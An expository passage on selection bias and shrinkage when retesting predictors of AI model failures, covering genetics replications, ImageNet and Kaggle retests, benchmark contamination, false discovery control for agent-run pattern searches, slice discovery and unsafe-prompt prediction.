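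The simplest measure of shrinkage is the validation effect divided by the discovery effect. For one predictor this ratio is very noisy. If the discovery estimate was 4.5 points and the true effect is 2, the ratio could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.3 to 1.2. The ratio works better for a whole list of predictors, with each effect counted as positive if it is in the direction first observed and negative otherwise. Across the findings from the earlier list of 10 real and 190 useless features, the average validation effect would be 0.48 times the average discovery effect. Dividing one average by the other is safer than averaging the separate ratios, because a few discovery estimates near zero can produce very large ratios.

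A second measure is the slope of a regression of validation effects on discovery effects, with one point for each feature. If true effects and errors are both normally distributed, the expected slope is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, the real share of a winner's lead in the earlier formula. In this model the slope is right on average even if the evaluator retests only the selected features, though it is less precise because their discovery estimates cover a narrow range. When a list contains a few strong features among many useless ones, the relationship is curved, so no single slope describes it well.

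The usual measure for a score that combines several predictors is the *calibration slope*. The evaluator freezes the score, applies it to new prompts and regresses the actual failures on the predicted log odds of failure. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, a prompt predicted to have four times the typical odds of failure has about twice the typical odds.

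Studies of whole regression models more often report the fall in $R^2$. The earlier regression of 100 models' scores on 50 irrelevant attributes had an expected $R^2$ of about 0.5. If those attributes are normally distributed and the evaluator applies the same fitted equation to new models, its squared errors will be about twice those from predicting the average score, so the new $R^2$ will be about −1. Some researchers instead report the squared correlation between predicted and actual scores, which can't go below zero and so wouldn't show that the equation predicts worse than the average. $R^2$ also falls when the new models differ less from one another, even if every coefficient was correct.

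### Why "significant again" is a poor test

Many researchers call a finding replicated if it reaches significance a second time. This test removes useless features, since usually none of the 9 or 10 that passed in the running example would pass again in the same direction. But the test also rejects most weak, real effects. In a second sample of the same size, a real 2-point feature would fail four times out of five, and the evaluator would wrongly dismiss it.

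A very large validation sample has the opposite problem. It could make an effect of 0.3 points statistically significant, and the evaluator would report that a 5-point finding had replicated even though the effect had almost disappeared.

Whether a finding counts as replicated also depends on the significance threshold. Palmer and Pe'er collected 1,652 independent findings that genome scans had tried to replicate, and 48% replicated at the 5% level but only 31% after a Bonferroni correction within each paper. It is more informative to report the new estimate with its confidence interval and compare it with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. For a long list of findings, a researcher can also add up the power of each retest to get the number of significant results to expect if the effects are real and of the assumed size.

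### What replications in genetics found

Geneticists have the best record of such retests. *The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) discusses a psoriasis study that compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 healthy people at about 480,000 markers (places in the genome where people differ). The researchers then measured ten of the strongest markers in 5,000 new patients and 5,000 new controls. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no link with the disease. The last column is the replication log odds ratio divided by the discovery log odds ratio.

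| Nearest gene | Discovery | Replication | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-B | 2.79 | 2.64 | 95% |
| UBLCP1 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 82% |
| ANXA6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 86% |
| IL13 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 76% |
| TNFAIP3 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 70% |
| STAT2 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 56% |
| IL23R | 1.35 | 1.13 | 41% |
| TSC1 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 37% |
| SMARCA4 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 27% |
| IL1RN | 1.21 | 1.08 | 40% |

All ten estimates moved towards 1. If the discovery estimates had been unbiased and independent, this would have had about a one in a thousand chance of happening. Together, the markers kept 70% of their originally estimated effect. The estimate for the marker near HLA-B shrank by less than one standard error. Its first estimate was more than 15 standard errors from zero, so the marker would have passed any reasonable cut-off without luck.

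A straight line through the ten markers' pairs of log odds ratios has a slope of 1.08 and an intercept of −0.16. The effects all shrank by somewhat similar amounts, whatever their size, so the weak markers lost most of their effect and the strong one lost almost none. Someone who saw only the slope might conclude that nothing had shrunk, so anyone who reports it should also report the intercept.

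The psoriasis data alone can't prove that selection caused the fall, because the new patients may have differed from the old ones. Palmer and Pe'er ran a stricter test by checking whether selection could explain how many replications failed. They found 332 papers on measurable traits that had attempted a replication, of which 100 reported enough detail to analyse. Taking the discovery estimates at face value, they calculated that 1,498 of the 1,652 findings should have been significant again at the 5% level, but only 793 were. After they corrected each estimate for the winner's curse, the expected number dropped to 888, so selection explained most of the gap.

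They traced the rest to two other problems. Many papers gave one maximum sample size for all their markers, although some markers had missing data, which made the replications look more powerful than they were. In 13 papers, the discovery and replication samples came from different continental ancestries. A marker often has no effect itself but tends to occur with a nearby variant that does, and the strength of that association differs between populations. For the 707 findings in the remaining 39 papers, the corrected estimates predicted 458 successful replications, and there were 457.

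The close match is partly luck. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, note that this kind of correction tends to correct too much, especially in small samples. Palmer and Pe'er also warn that ancestry and sample-size reporting may reflect another difference between the papers, and that they studied only replications by the original teams, which might succeed more often than replications by outsiders. Still, 35% of the findings in those 39 papers failed to reach significance again, which is about what we would expect if nothing unusual had gone wrong in the field.

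Forde and colleagues removed differences between populations by splitting UK Biobank, a large British health database, at random into halves of about 166,000 people. They searched one half for markers and measured their effects in the other, then swapped the roles. For height, 64% and 68% of the significant markers had smaller effects in the other half. For body mass index, the figures were 71% and 80%. These rose to about 84% in both directions with a much looser cut-off, which lets in many more weak or useless markers.

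The results for type 2 diabetes were stranger. In one direction, 29 of the 31 significant markers had larger effects on retest, and in the other, all 76 had smaller ones. But neighbouring markers are strongly correlated, and after removing near-duplicates, Forde and colleagues had two independent markers in one direction and four in the other. Overlapping prompt features could similarly make most effects grow or shrink together on retest.

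### Other reasons for a fall

A discovery effect $b_1$ and a validation effect $b_2$ can differ for several reasons at once. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the true effects under the conditions of each sample. Then

$$b_1 - b_2 = (b_1 - \beta_1) + (\beta_1 - \beta_2) + (\beta_2 - b_2)$$

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses this division for falls in a model's accuracy, and it works equally well for a predictor's effect. Selection bias is part of the first term, $b_1 - \beta_1$. The middle term is a real change in the effect, and the last is chance error in the new sample. If the two samples are random parts of one collection, with the same model and grader, the middle term is zero, and any average fall across many predictors comes from selection.

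When a random split isn't possible, researchers can check for other causes of shrinkage by using features that someone named before seeing any data. Selection can't have inflated the effects of these features, so if their effects shrink on the new sample as much as those of the selected features, something other than selection is responsible.

**Distribution shift.** An evaluator might find that negations predict failure on exam questions and then retest them on customers' messages. To isolate the shift, they would test the frozen predictor on new exam questions too. The fall from old exam questions to new ones reflects selection, and the further fall from exam questions to messages reflects the change of material. The effect of a feature that merely accompanies the real cause, like a marker near a causal gene, can disappear completely when the material changes. (Probes inside models often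 have trouble with new kinds of data, as a later section describes.)

**Changing the labels or the grader** can also shrink an effect. Suppose a new grader wrongly passes a share $e_1$ of true failures and wrongly fails a share $e_0$ of good answers, and neither share depends on the feature. If the true failure rate is $p$, the recorded rate is $p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_0$, so every difference between two failure rates is multiplied by $1 - e_0 - e_1$. With 10% errors of each kind, a 5-point effect becomes 4 points. The evaluator can isolate the change due to grading by having the old and new graders score the same stored answers.

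Developers often replace the target model with a new version, which may no longer have the weakness. Testing for this means running both versions on the same validation prompts, which requires continued access to the old one. An effect can also shrink because the model fails less in general. If the failure rates with and without a feature fall from 22% and 18% to 5.5% and 4.5%, the difference drops from 4 points to 1, but the feature still raises the risk of failure by the same proportion. Reporting both the difference and the ratio of the two rates shows this.

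The first test set may be **contaminated**, meaning that the model saw its questions and answers during training. If older questions are more likely to have leaked, "written before 2022" will look like a predictor of success, but the effect will vanish on new questions. The cleanest comparison is between leaked and unleaked questions from the same test set. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) sets up this comparison with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by training models on 660 of its 1,319 test questions and keeping the other 659 out of all training data.

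Outside an experiment, evaluators rarely know which questions leaked, so they write new ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers commissioned 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. The new problems were probably not much harder, because the leading models' scores would then have dropped too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models (models that have had only their initial training) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

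The effects of contamination are also easy to confuse with those of a model update. In experiments on small models, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training can overwrite memorised test problems. A newer version of a model may then score worse on the old test without having lost any ability.

**Dependence between the two samples** hides shrinkage. If the errors in the two samples have correlation $\rho$, the validation estimate keeps a share $\rho$ of the original inflation. Two equal samples with half their prompts in common have a correlation of about 0.5, so the 2-point feature would average 3.25 points on validation instead of 2. Having paraphrases of the same question, or prompts from one template, in both samples has a similar effect. Rerunning the same 2,000 prompts is worse, because it produces new answers but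 keeps the sampling error from the choice of prompts. To check for dependence, the evaluator can remove every validation prompt that shares a source or template with a discovery prompt and see whether the effect falls further.

### The ImageNet and Kaggle retests

Two studies in 2019 tested whether years of competition on the same test sets had inflated the scores of image classifiers and other machine learning models. The models are now outdated, but the studies remain among the clearest attempts to separate selection bias from other causes of shrinkage.

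Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had compared models for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible, down to the instructions for the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for only about 1 point of that drop.

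Yet the models kept almost the same order. If researchers had selected models that happened to do well on the old images, later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. This is strong evidence against selection as the main cause.

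It doesn't rule out selection altogether. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unaffected, much as in the psoriasis data. Harder images alone can also produce a slope above 1, because good models bunch together near the top on an easy test and spread out on a harder one. In the paper's simple illustrative model of difficulty, a shift that takes one classifier from 83% to 67% would take another from 93% to 84%, widening a 10-point gap to 16 or 17 points. That widening could mask a modest amount of overfitting.

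The better evidence for a change in the images came from varying how they were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers whether each candidate picture showed the right object, and called the share who said yes its *selection frequency*. They then made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on a set with higher frequencies, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest frequencies.

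Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that a winner's curse had also distorted the matching. Most candidate pictures were less clear than ImageNet's, so a candidate that scored as well as an ImageNet picture with only ten workers had probably been lucky. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look like two-headed coins until they are flipped again. With 40 new workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the supposedly matched set, although the new set had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy unexplained, which is the most that overfitting to the old test set and all other remaining causes could together account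 for.

Kaggle offers a more direct test, since it usually divides its test data into public and private parts at random. Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most competitions the two scores agreed closely. Among the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gaps were mostly within 2 points of zero and about as often positive as negative. The five competitions with larger gaps had a non-random split or a very small test set. The highest-scoring submissions showed some signs of mild overfitting, but typically of less than 1 point.

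Individual contestants can still overfit to the public scores. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the leader on the public scores had tuned his settings semi-automatically to raise them, and he finished eighth on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that public leaderboards are easy to overfit, but many of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so they can't show what is typical. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed six contests and found no substantial overfitting to validation data that contestants had used repeatedly. It suggests that the public score may have helped contestants notice when they were overfitting.

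The Kaggle results are reassuring largely because the test sets are big. One of the busiest competitions had 59,657 public examples and an accuracy of around 55%, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points. Even if all of its 24,532 submissions had been equally good and independent, the best score would have been only about 0.8 points too high. Selection can inflate scores much more on small test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points, and the best of 10,000 equally good, independent entries would score about 19 points too high. Real entries share many of their errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller.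 A search for predictors with 2,000 prompts and a standard error of 1.8 points for each effect falls between these two cases, and a search based on 20 failures is closer to the ARC case.

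## Do patterns found in prompts and tasks hold up when retested?

A failure pattern, unlike a single bad answer, should also appear on new prompts of the same kind, so the natural test is to write some and see how often the model fails.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) retested two mistakes they had noticed in models available in early 2025. Some models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first. On newly generated questions in this format, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got over 85% wrong, while some other models had no trouble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the answer to a division when it was already a whole number. It did this on 20% of new problems whose answer was a prime number.

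Both rates come from new questions, so they aren't inflated the way a first measurement is. Reporting only the patterns that held up would bring back some bias, but not enough to turn a rare mistake into an 85% failure rate. The new questions followed a template, so the rates may not apply to questions phrased differently.

Vendrow and colleagues checked questions from 15 well-known benchmarks and found that, on most of the benchmarks, wrong answer keys or badly written questions caused over half of the models' apparent errors. A search through uncleaned results could easily find features that predict bad questions. Those features would still predict apparent errors on new questions from the same source, though they would provide no information about the model.

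### When language models search for patterns

Developers can also have a language model search for patterns. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often the patterns found this way are real. In their experiments, an agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps) sends a limited number of queries to a target model and then lists the patterns it has found. In one of the five tasks, the agent had to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for prompts that lead an image generator to draw cats of a particular colour.

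The study compared five existing search methods. In all of them, the agent decided what counted as a pattern using its own judgement, with no statistical test. The researchers then sent 100 fresh queries for each claimed pattern. The table gives the estimated false discovery rate, averaged over the text tasks and the image tasks.

| Method | What the agent does | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
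| Self-report | Asks the target model about its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | Works through a fixed list of topics | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | Does the same with several answers per topic | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes edge cases in response to earlier answers | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | Adapts its queries and keeps a research log | 0.27 | 0.53 |

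Madras and colleagues report overall false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95, which they consider too high to be usable where reliability matters most. Rates for single tasks varied even more, from 0.08 to 1.00, and depended on which model ran the search, though not consistently. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 0.83 when a Gemini model ran the search and 0.08 when a Claude model did. With the investigator agent, the Gemini model had the lower rate, 0.19 compared with 0.45 for the Claude model.

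The simplest way to estimate these rates, counting a claim as false whenever the 100 fresh queries don't give a significant result, can count true claims as false. Requiring a finding to be "significant again" has the same flaw. If an agent claims that a model does something more than 20% of the time and the true rate is 25%, the 100 queries will confirm the claim only about 28% of the time.

The team therefore relied mainly on the Storey estimator. When there is no pattern, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false claims should have p-values above 0.5. Few of the real ones will, so doubling the number of claims above 0.5 estimates how many are false. The two ways of counting mostly agreed on average.

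Selection bias probably explains only part of the high rates. Self-report did worst on the text tasks, even though it involves no measurements and so gives the agent no lucky results to pick from. In one case it led to the claim that an image model's accuracy at mirroring complex patterns fell below 90%, but the model succeeded in 99 of 100 tests. Methods that query the target are more prone to selection bias, because an agent may base a claim on a few striking answers. An investigator agent claimed that the same model's accuracy fell below 90% on half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model got 95 out of 100 right.

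### Limiting the share of false findings

The standard way to keep the false discovery rate low is a procedure Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. The researcher picks a target rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest. They find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$, and keep the first $k$ findings. In the running example of 10 real features and 190 useless ones, the procedure would keep about four of the real features, half as many as the plain 5% test would, but usually none of the useless ones.

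An agent's search doesn't fit this procedure well. The agent may propose many overlapping hypotheses, which makes the tests dependent on each other, and the procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence. The agent will also have reason to collect more data on hypotheses that look promising. If it keeps adding data and recalculating an ordinary p-value until the result is significant, useless hypotheses will pass much more than 5% of the time.

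**E-values** avoid both problems. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if there is no pattern. It can be thought of as the result of a bet. Someone who stakes one dollar against a true hypothesis at fair odds can't expect to make money, so if they end up with 50 dollars, the hypothesis is probably false. A p-value can be turned into an e-value with the formula

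$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. With $\kappa = 1/2$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.64 becomes 0.625. The researcher can multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh queries. Two batches with p-values of 0.01 give $5 \times 5 = 25$, and a disappointing third batch with a p-value of 0.64 lowers the total to about 16. If there is no pattern, each new batch multiplies the total by 1 or less on average, whatever happened before. The agent can therefore look at the total after every batch and decide whether to go on.

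The **e-BH rule** is a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. Given $K$ hypotheses and a target false discovery rate $\alpha$, it keeps the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass on its own, but if four hypotheses have e-values of at least 50, all four pass.

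The proof is short. If the rule keeps $k$ hypotheses, each false one adds $1/k$ to the false share of the list. Since every hypothesis on the list has $e \ge K/(k\alpha)$, it follows that $1/k \le \alpha e/K$. Adding this up over all the hypotheses with no real pattern gives

$$\text{FDR} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{h\ \text{with no pattern}} E[e_h] \;\le\; \alpha$$

because each of these e-values averages at most 1 and there are at most $K$ of them. The argument only uses averages, so the hypotheses can overlap in any way.

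This flexibility reduces statistical power. With $\kappa = 1/2$, an e-value of 50 requires a p-value of 0.0001, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept a p-value of 0.02 for the fourth finding out of 20. Madras and colleagues used an improved version of e-BH that recovers some of the lost power.

They added e-BH to each of the five search methods, using half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. The false discovery rate fell to 0.02 or less on the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks, against a target of 0.1. They suspect that the excess on some image tasks comes from claims that were hard to test as worded. The methods also lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. Part of this loss must come from searching with only half as many queries. The 36% figure may also be slightly too high, because they counted every discovery that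 passed the retest as true, and a few false claims will pass by luck.

#### The DISCO algorithm

e-BH has another weakness in this setting, which is that $K$ has to be fixed before the search starts. An agent that allows for 40 hypotheses and ends up testing 10 will face a threshold four times higher than necessary. Using the actual number would break the proof, because that number may depend on the evidence. (For example, an agent might stop proposing new hypotheses once it has found a strong one.) Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to allow the actual number by hiding most of the evidence from the agent. It works as follows:

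1. The agent chooses a hypothesis it has already tested or proposes a new one. For a new one, it commits to a statistical test before seeing any answers.
2. A separate model, which has seen no earlier answers, writes a batch of queries.
3. The target model answers them, and DISCO converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running total for that hypothesis.
4. DISCO closes the hypothesis once its total reaches a preset ceiling (50 in the main experiments) or once it has had a maximum number of batches (three).
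5. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses that the agent actually tested.

Between batches, the agent sees only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong. A useless hypothesis still has a small chance of reaching the ceiling, so the guarantee should hold in about 97% of runs.

DISCO found about seven confirmed patterns per run on both the text and image tasks, with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01 or less. The investigator agent found 4.0 on text and 3.5 on images, and adding e-BH reduced these to 3.0 and 2.4. Some of the gap between DISCO and the agent may reflect the limit on how many claims the older methods could submit. DISCO did poorly on the task of mirroring patterns, where it confirmed about one finding per run, compared with about two for the unrestricted investigator agent.

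Hiding evidence from the agent didn't seem to hurt its search for patterns. One variant of DISCO let the agent see the exact totals and details of the answers, which weakened the guarantee. This variant confirmed 5.3 patterns per run on the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the restricted version, and the two were about equal on images.

It is less clear how much the guarantee itself added. A simpler rule, which accepts any hypothesis as soon as its e-value passes 10, confirmed 7.9 patterns on text and 5.9 on images, also with a false discovery rate of about 0.01. That rule failed in a simulation where real patterns were very rare. It probably did well on the actual tasks because the agents' proposals were often right, but a developer can't know beforehand whether they will be.

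#### Why the real effects are still too large

None of these procedures corrects the estimated size of an effect, and a stricter rule makes the exaggeration worse, as the Bonferroni correction did. In the running example, the roughly four real features that pass Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure have a true effect of 5 points, but their estimates average nearly 7. DISCO has a similar problem, since a hypothesis that reaches the ceiling early has usually been tested on a batch that favored it by chance.

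To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, a developer should therefore use only the 100 fresh queries, and do so for every finding, including those that fail the retest. Even a good estimate applies only to similarly written prompts, because a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in another way, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. Later sections discuss knockoffs, another way to control the false discovery rate, and ways to correct effect sizes without new data.

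### Slices with many errors

A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a property and on which a model does worse than average, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices without a list of properties to check. They typically group similar inputs that the model got wrong. A person then describes what the inputs in each group have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. They ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model, now long out of date, that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 images from each slice and described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. For comparison, the students did the same for random collections of the model's errors.

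The researchers then gathered images that matched each description. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the same object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check. Of these, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. These percentages may be a little too high, since the matching images seem to have come from the same collection that the algorithms had searched.

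Earlier work often judged an algorithm by whether its slices were coherent, meaning that one description fits most of the images in a slice. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between coherence and correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms. Coherence had a correlation of 0.06 with correctness and 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap. The sample of about 80 descriptions is large enough to rule out a strong link but not a weak one.

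They attribute this to the algorithms' search for errors, which may pick out the failures in a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. It would fail on about 30 of 100 photographs of trains in snow, and an algorithm could put 20 of those failures together. Snow would then seem to be the problem, because every photograph in the group would show snow and be an error. On new photographs of trains in snow, the model would still miss 30%, the same rate as for other trains. This is also selection bias, but here the algorithm has selected the examples rather than the feature.

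Three participants described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms. So a slice is better seen as a source of several hypotheses, each of which needs its own test.

Newer methods don't necessarily solve this. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use them to predict a label. Its method identifies the concepts that contribute most to errors, groups misclassified images by those concepts, and describes each group with the concepts that best characterise it. This ties the descriptions to the model's own computation, whereas many earlier methods relied on a separate language model. But the groups contain only misclassified images, so each has a 100% error rate by construction. Showing that the model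 does worse on dark skin, for example, also requires the images it classified correctly.

Konforti and colleagues evaluate the method by whether it recovers well-known biases. This shows that it can find real problems, but not how many of the other groups it finds are real. They also rank groups partly by how similar their members are, which is a form of coherence and so may not reliably predict which groups would pass a retest.

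### Prompts that look safe

Evaluators also set aside prompts on which the model seems to do well, which leads them to underestimate risk for the same reason that selecting prompts that seem dangerous leads them to overestimate it. If a model fails on a given prompt with probability $p$ each time, it gets through five tries without a failure with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is 59% for a prompt with a 10% failure rate. Every prompt that gets through has an observed failure rate of zero, so its true rate is either zero or higher than the observed one.

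Broadwater and Broadwater measured how much risk a small sample hides. They took the safety prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five tries and looked at a separate run with 150 answers to each. At least one of those answers was unsafe for 790 of 4,923 such prompts (16.0%) with Qwen 2.5 7B and for 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) with Gemma 3n E4B.

The apparently dangerous prompts failed less often when retested, though the drop was probably modest. In the first run on Gemma, 84 prompts failed at least once, and together they failed on about 43% of their answers. The overall failure rate was the same in the second run, but some of the failures now came from the apparently safe prompts, so the average for those 84 must have fallen, to 41% at most. Eight of them didn't fail once in 150 answers in the second run.

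The 16.0% figure is the share of prompts with at least one failure, and it would rise with more tries per prompt. The chance of failure on any one answer may be small, since one failure in 150 answers is a rate of under 1%. But a developer whose users send such a prompt thousands of times should expect some unsafe answers.

Grading errors could also inflate the figure. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human grader on 80% of a sample of 200. A prompt counts as failing if even one of its 150 answers is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, at random, about 14% of prompts with only safe answers would appear to fail. Gemma's figure was 3.8%, so such errors were probably rarer than this, at least on its answers, but it would be worth having a person check the prompts with only one flagged answer.

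#### Predicting where the hidden failures are

To avoid running every prompt 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail. They trained a model on the results of the first five tries, using the 35 text features described earlier and a list of 1,024 numbers representing each prompt's meaning. They divided the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, which is called *out-of-fold* scoring. They kept all prompts with the same intent in the same part, so the model couldn't do well just by matching prompts to close relatives in its training data.

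Among Qwen's apparently safe prompts, the 10% with the highest scores had a hidden failure rate of 40.8%, 2.54 times the overall rate of 16.0%. This ratio, called the *lift*, was 1.87 for Gemma. The scores come from prompts the model hadn't trained on, and the failures from a separate run, so these figures are free of the inflation that affects a first measurement. They show that features of prompts can predict failure beyond the data in which researchers found them, at least within one benchmark.

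The scores are much more useful for deciding where to test next than for declaring a prompt safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, and over four fifths of Gemma's, were outside the top 10%. It's also unclear which features make the scores predictive. Ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed gave lifts of 2.40 and 1.68. Ranking them by length gave 1.64 for Gemma but 0.82 for Qwen, which is worse than choosing at random.

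A large lift can be misleading when it is based on very few failures. The study's highest lift, 4.98, came from finding one of only two hidden failures in one comparison, part of a smaller test on another benchmark. In the other three comparisons on that benchmark, which had 8 to 21 hidden failures, the lift was between 1.25 and 2.46.

### Regressions on many features of the input

Two studies use regressions to explain failures by features of the input, but they consider very different numbers of features. Kwa and colleagues, at the research organisation METR, scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors. Under the earlier rule of thumb of at most one candidate for every four observations, 16 factors need at least 64 tasks. The study had 170 tasks in total, so the number of factors isn't alarming.

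Their main finding is also fairly safe from selection bias, because it concerns how messy a task is overall and doesn't depend on picking the most predictive factor. Singling out one factor would be riskier, because even if all 16 were useless, the strongest would appear to be about 1.8 standard errors above zero on average. A proper retest would need new tasks, rated for messiness by people who don't know how the models did on them.

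In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used 124 linguistic features, such as sentence length and the proportion of verbs, to predict how well each prompt worked. The prompts asked a model to sort software requirements into two classes and contained a definition of each class. The researchers started from 100 pairs of definitions and had a language model write 90 paraphrases of each pair, which gave 9,000 prompts. They ran these on five models. The best of their five regression methods, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), reached an $R^2$ between 0.38 and 0.42.

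To get these figures, Motger and colleagues divided the 9,000 prompts into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The figures could still be inflated, although this would normally be a small concern with 9,000 prompts and 124 features. They spread each type of paraphrase evenly over the ten parts, but they describe no step that keeps paraphrases of the same definitions together. When the regression predicts the result for one paraphrase, its training data will usually include about 80 others of the same definitions.

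Some of the original definitions probably work better than others, for reasons that may have nothing to do with grammar. A regression that can identify which original a paraphrase came from can therefore predict its result without learning anything about language in general. Random forests are good at matching near-duplicates, and linear methods are much worse at it. The linear method in the study reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.16. We would expect this if the forest were matching paraphrases from the same original, but also if the effects of language are complicated.

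Of all the features, the proportion of compound nouns had the strongest link to poor results, and the most common compounds included "quality requirements" and "performance efficiency". Models may handle compound nouns poorly, or a few definitions full of technical terms may have worked badly and kept those terms in all their paraphrases. The number of independent observations for a question like this is closer to 100 than to 9,000, and is smaller than the number of features.

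Motger and colleagues also report that the important features were much the same for all five models, with correlations between the rankings of 0.86 to 0.95. This is weaker support than it seems, because all five models were given the same prompts, so any chance quirk in the choice of the 100 originals would affect them all. A better test would be to hold out all paraphrases of an original together, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with prompts of the same intent. If $R^2$ stayed near 0.4 in that test, developers would have good reason to use these features to screen new prompts.

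## Do features found inside a model hold up when retested?

Researchers who look for predictors inside a model have far more candidates than those who study prompts. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. If no neuron were linked to hallucination and the chance errors in the estimates were independent, the strongest estimated link would still be about 4.7 standard errors above zero.

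Studies of this kind usually report the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 500 hallucinated answers and 500 correct ones, the best of those useless neurons would have an AUC of nearly 0.59.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but one layer of even a tiny model can have 32,768 of them.

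Selection can happen at several points. Researchers choose which units to use, either by ranking them one at a time or by fitting a penalised regression to all of them, and they choose how many to keep. They also choose the layer, often by training a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations of every layer and keeping the best one. Anyone using the probe as an alarm also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. The AUC doesn't depend on this threshold, so the threshold can fail on new data even when the published AUC is accurate.

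### The "hallucination neurons" re-examined

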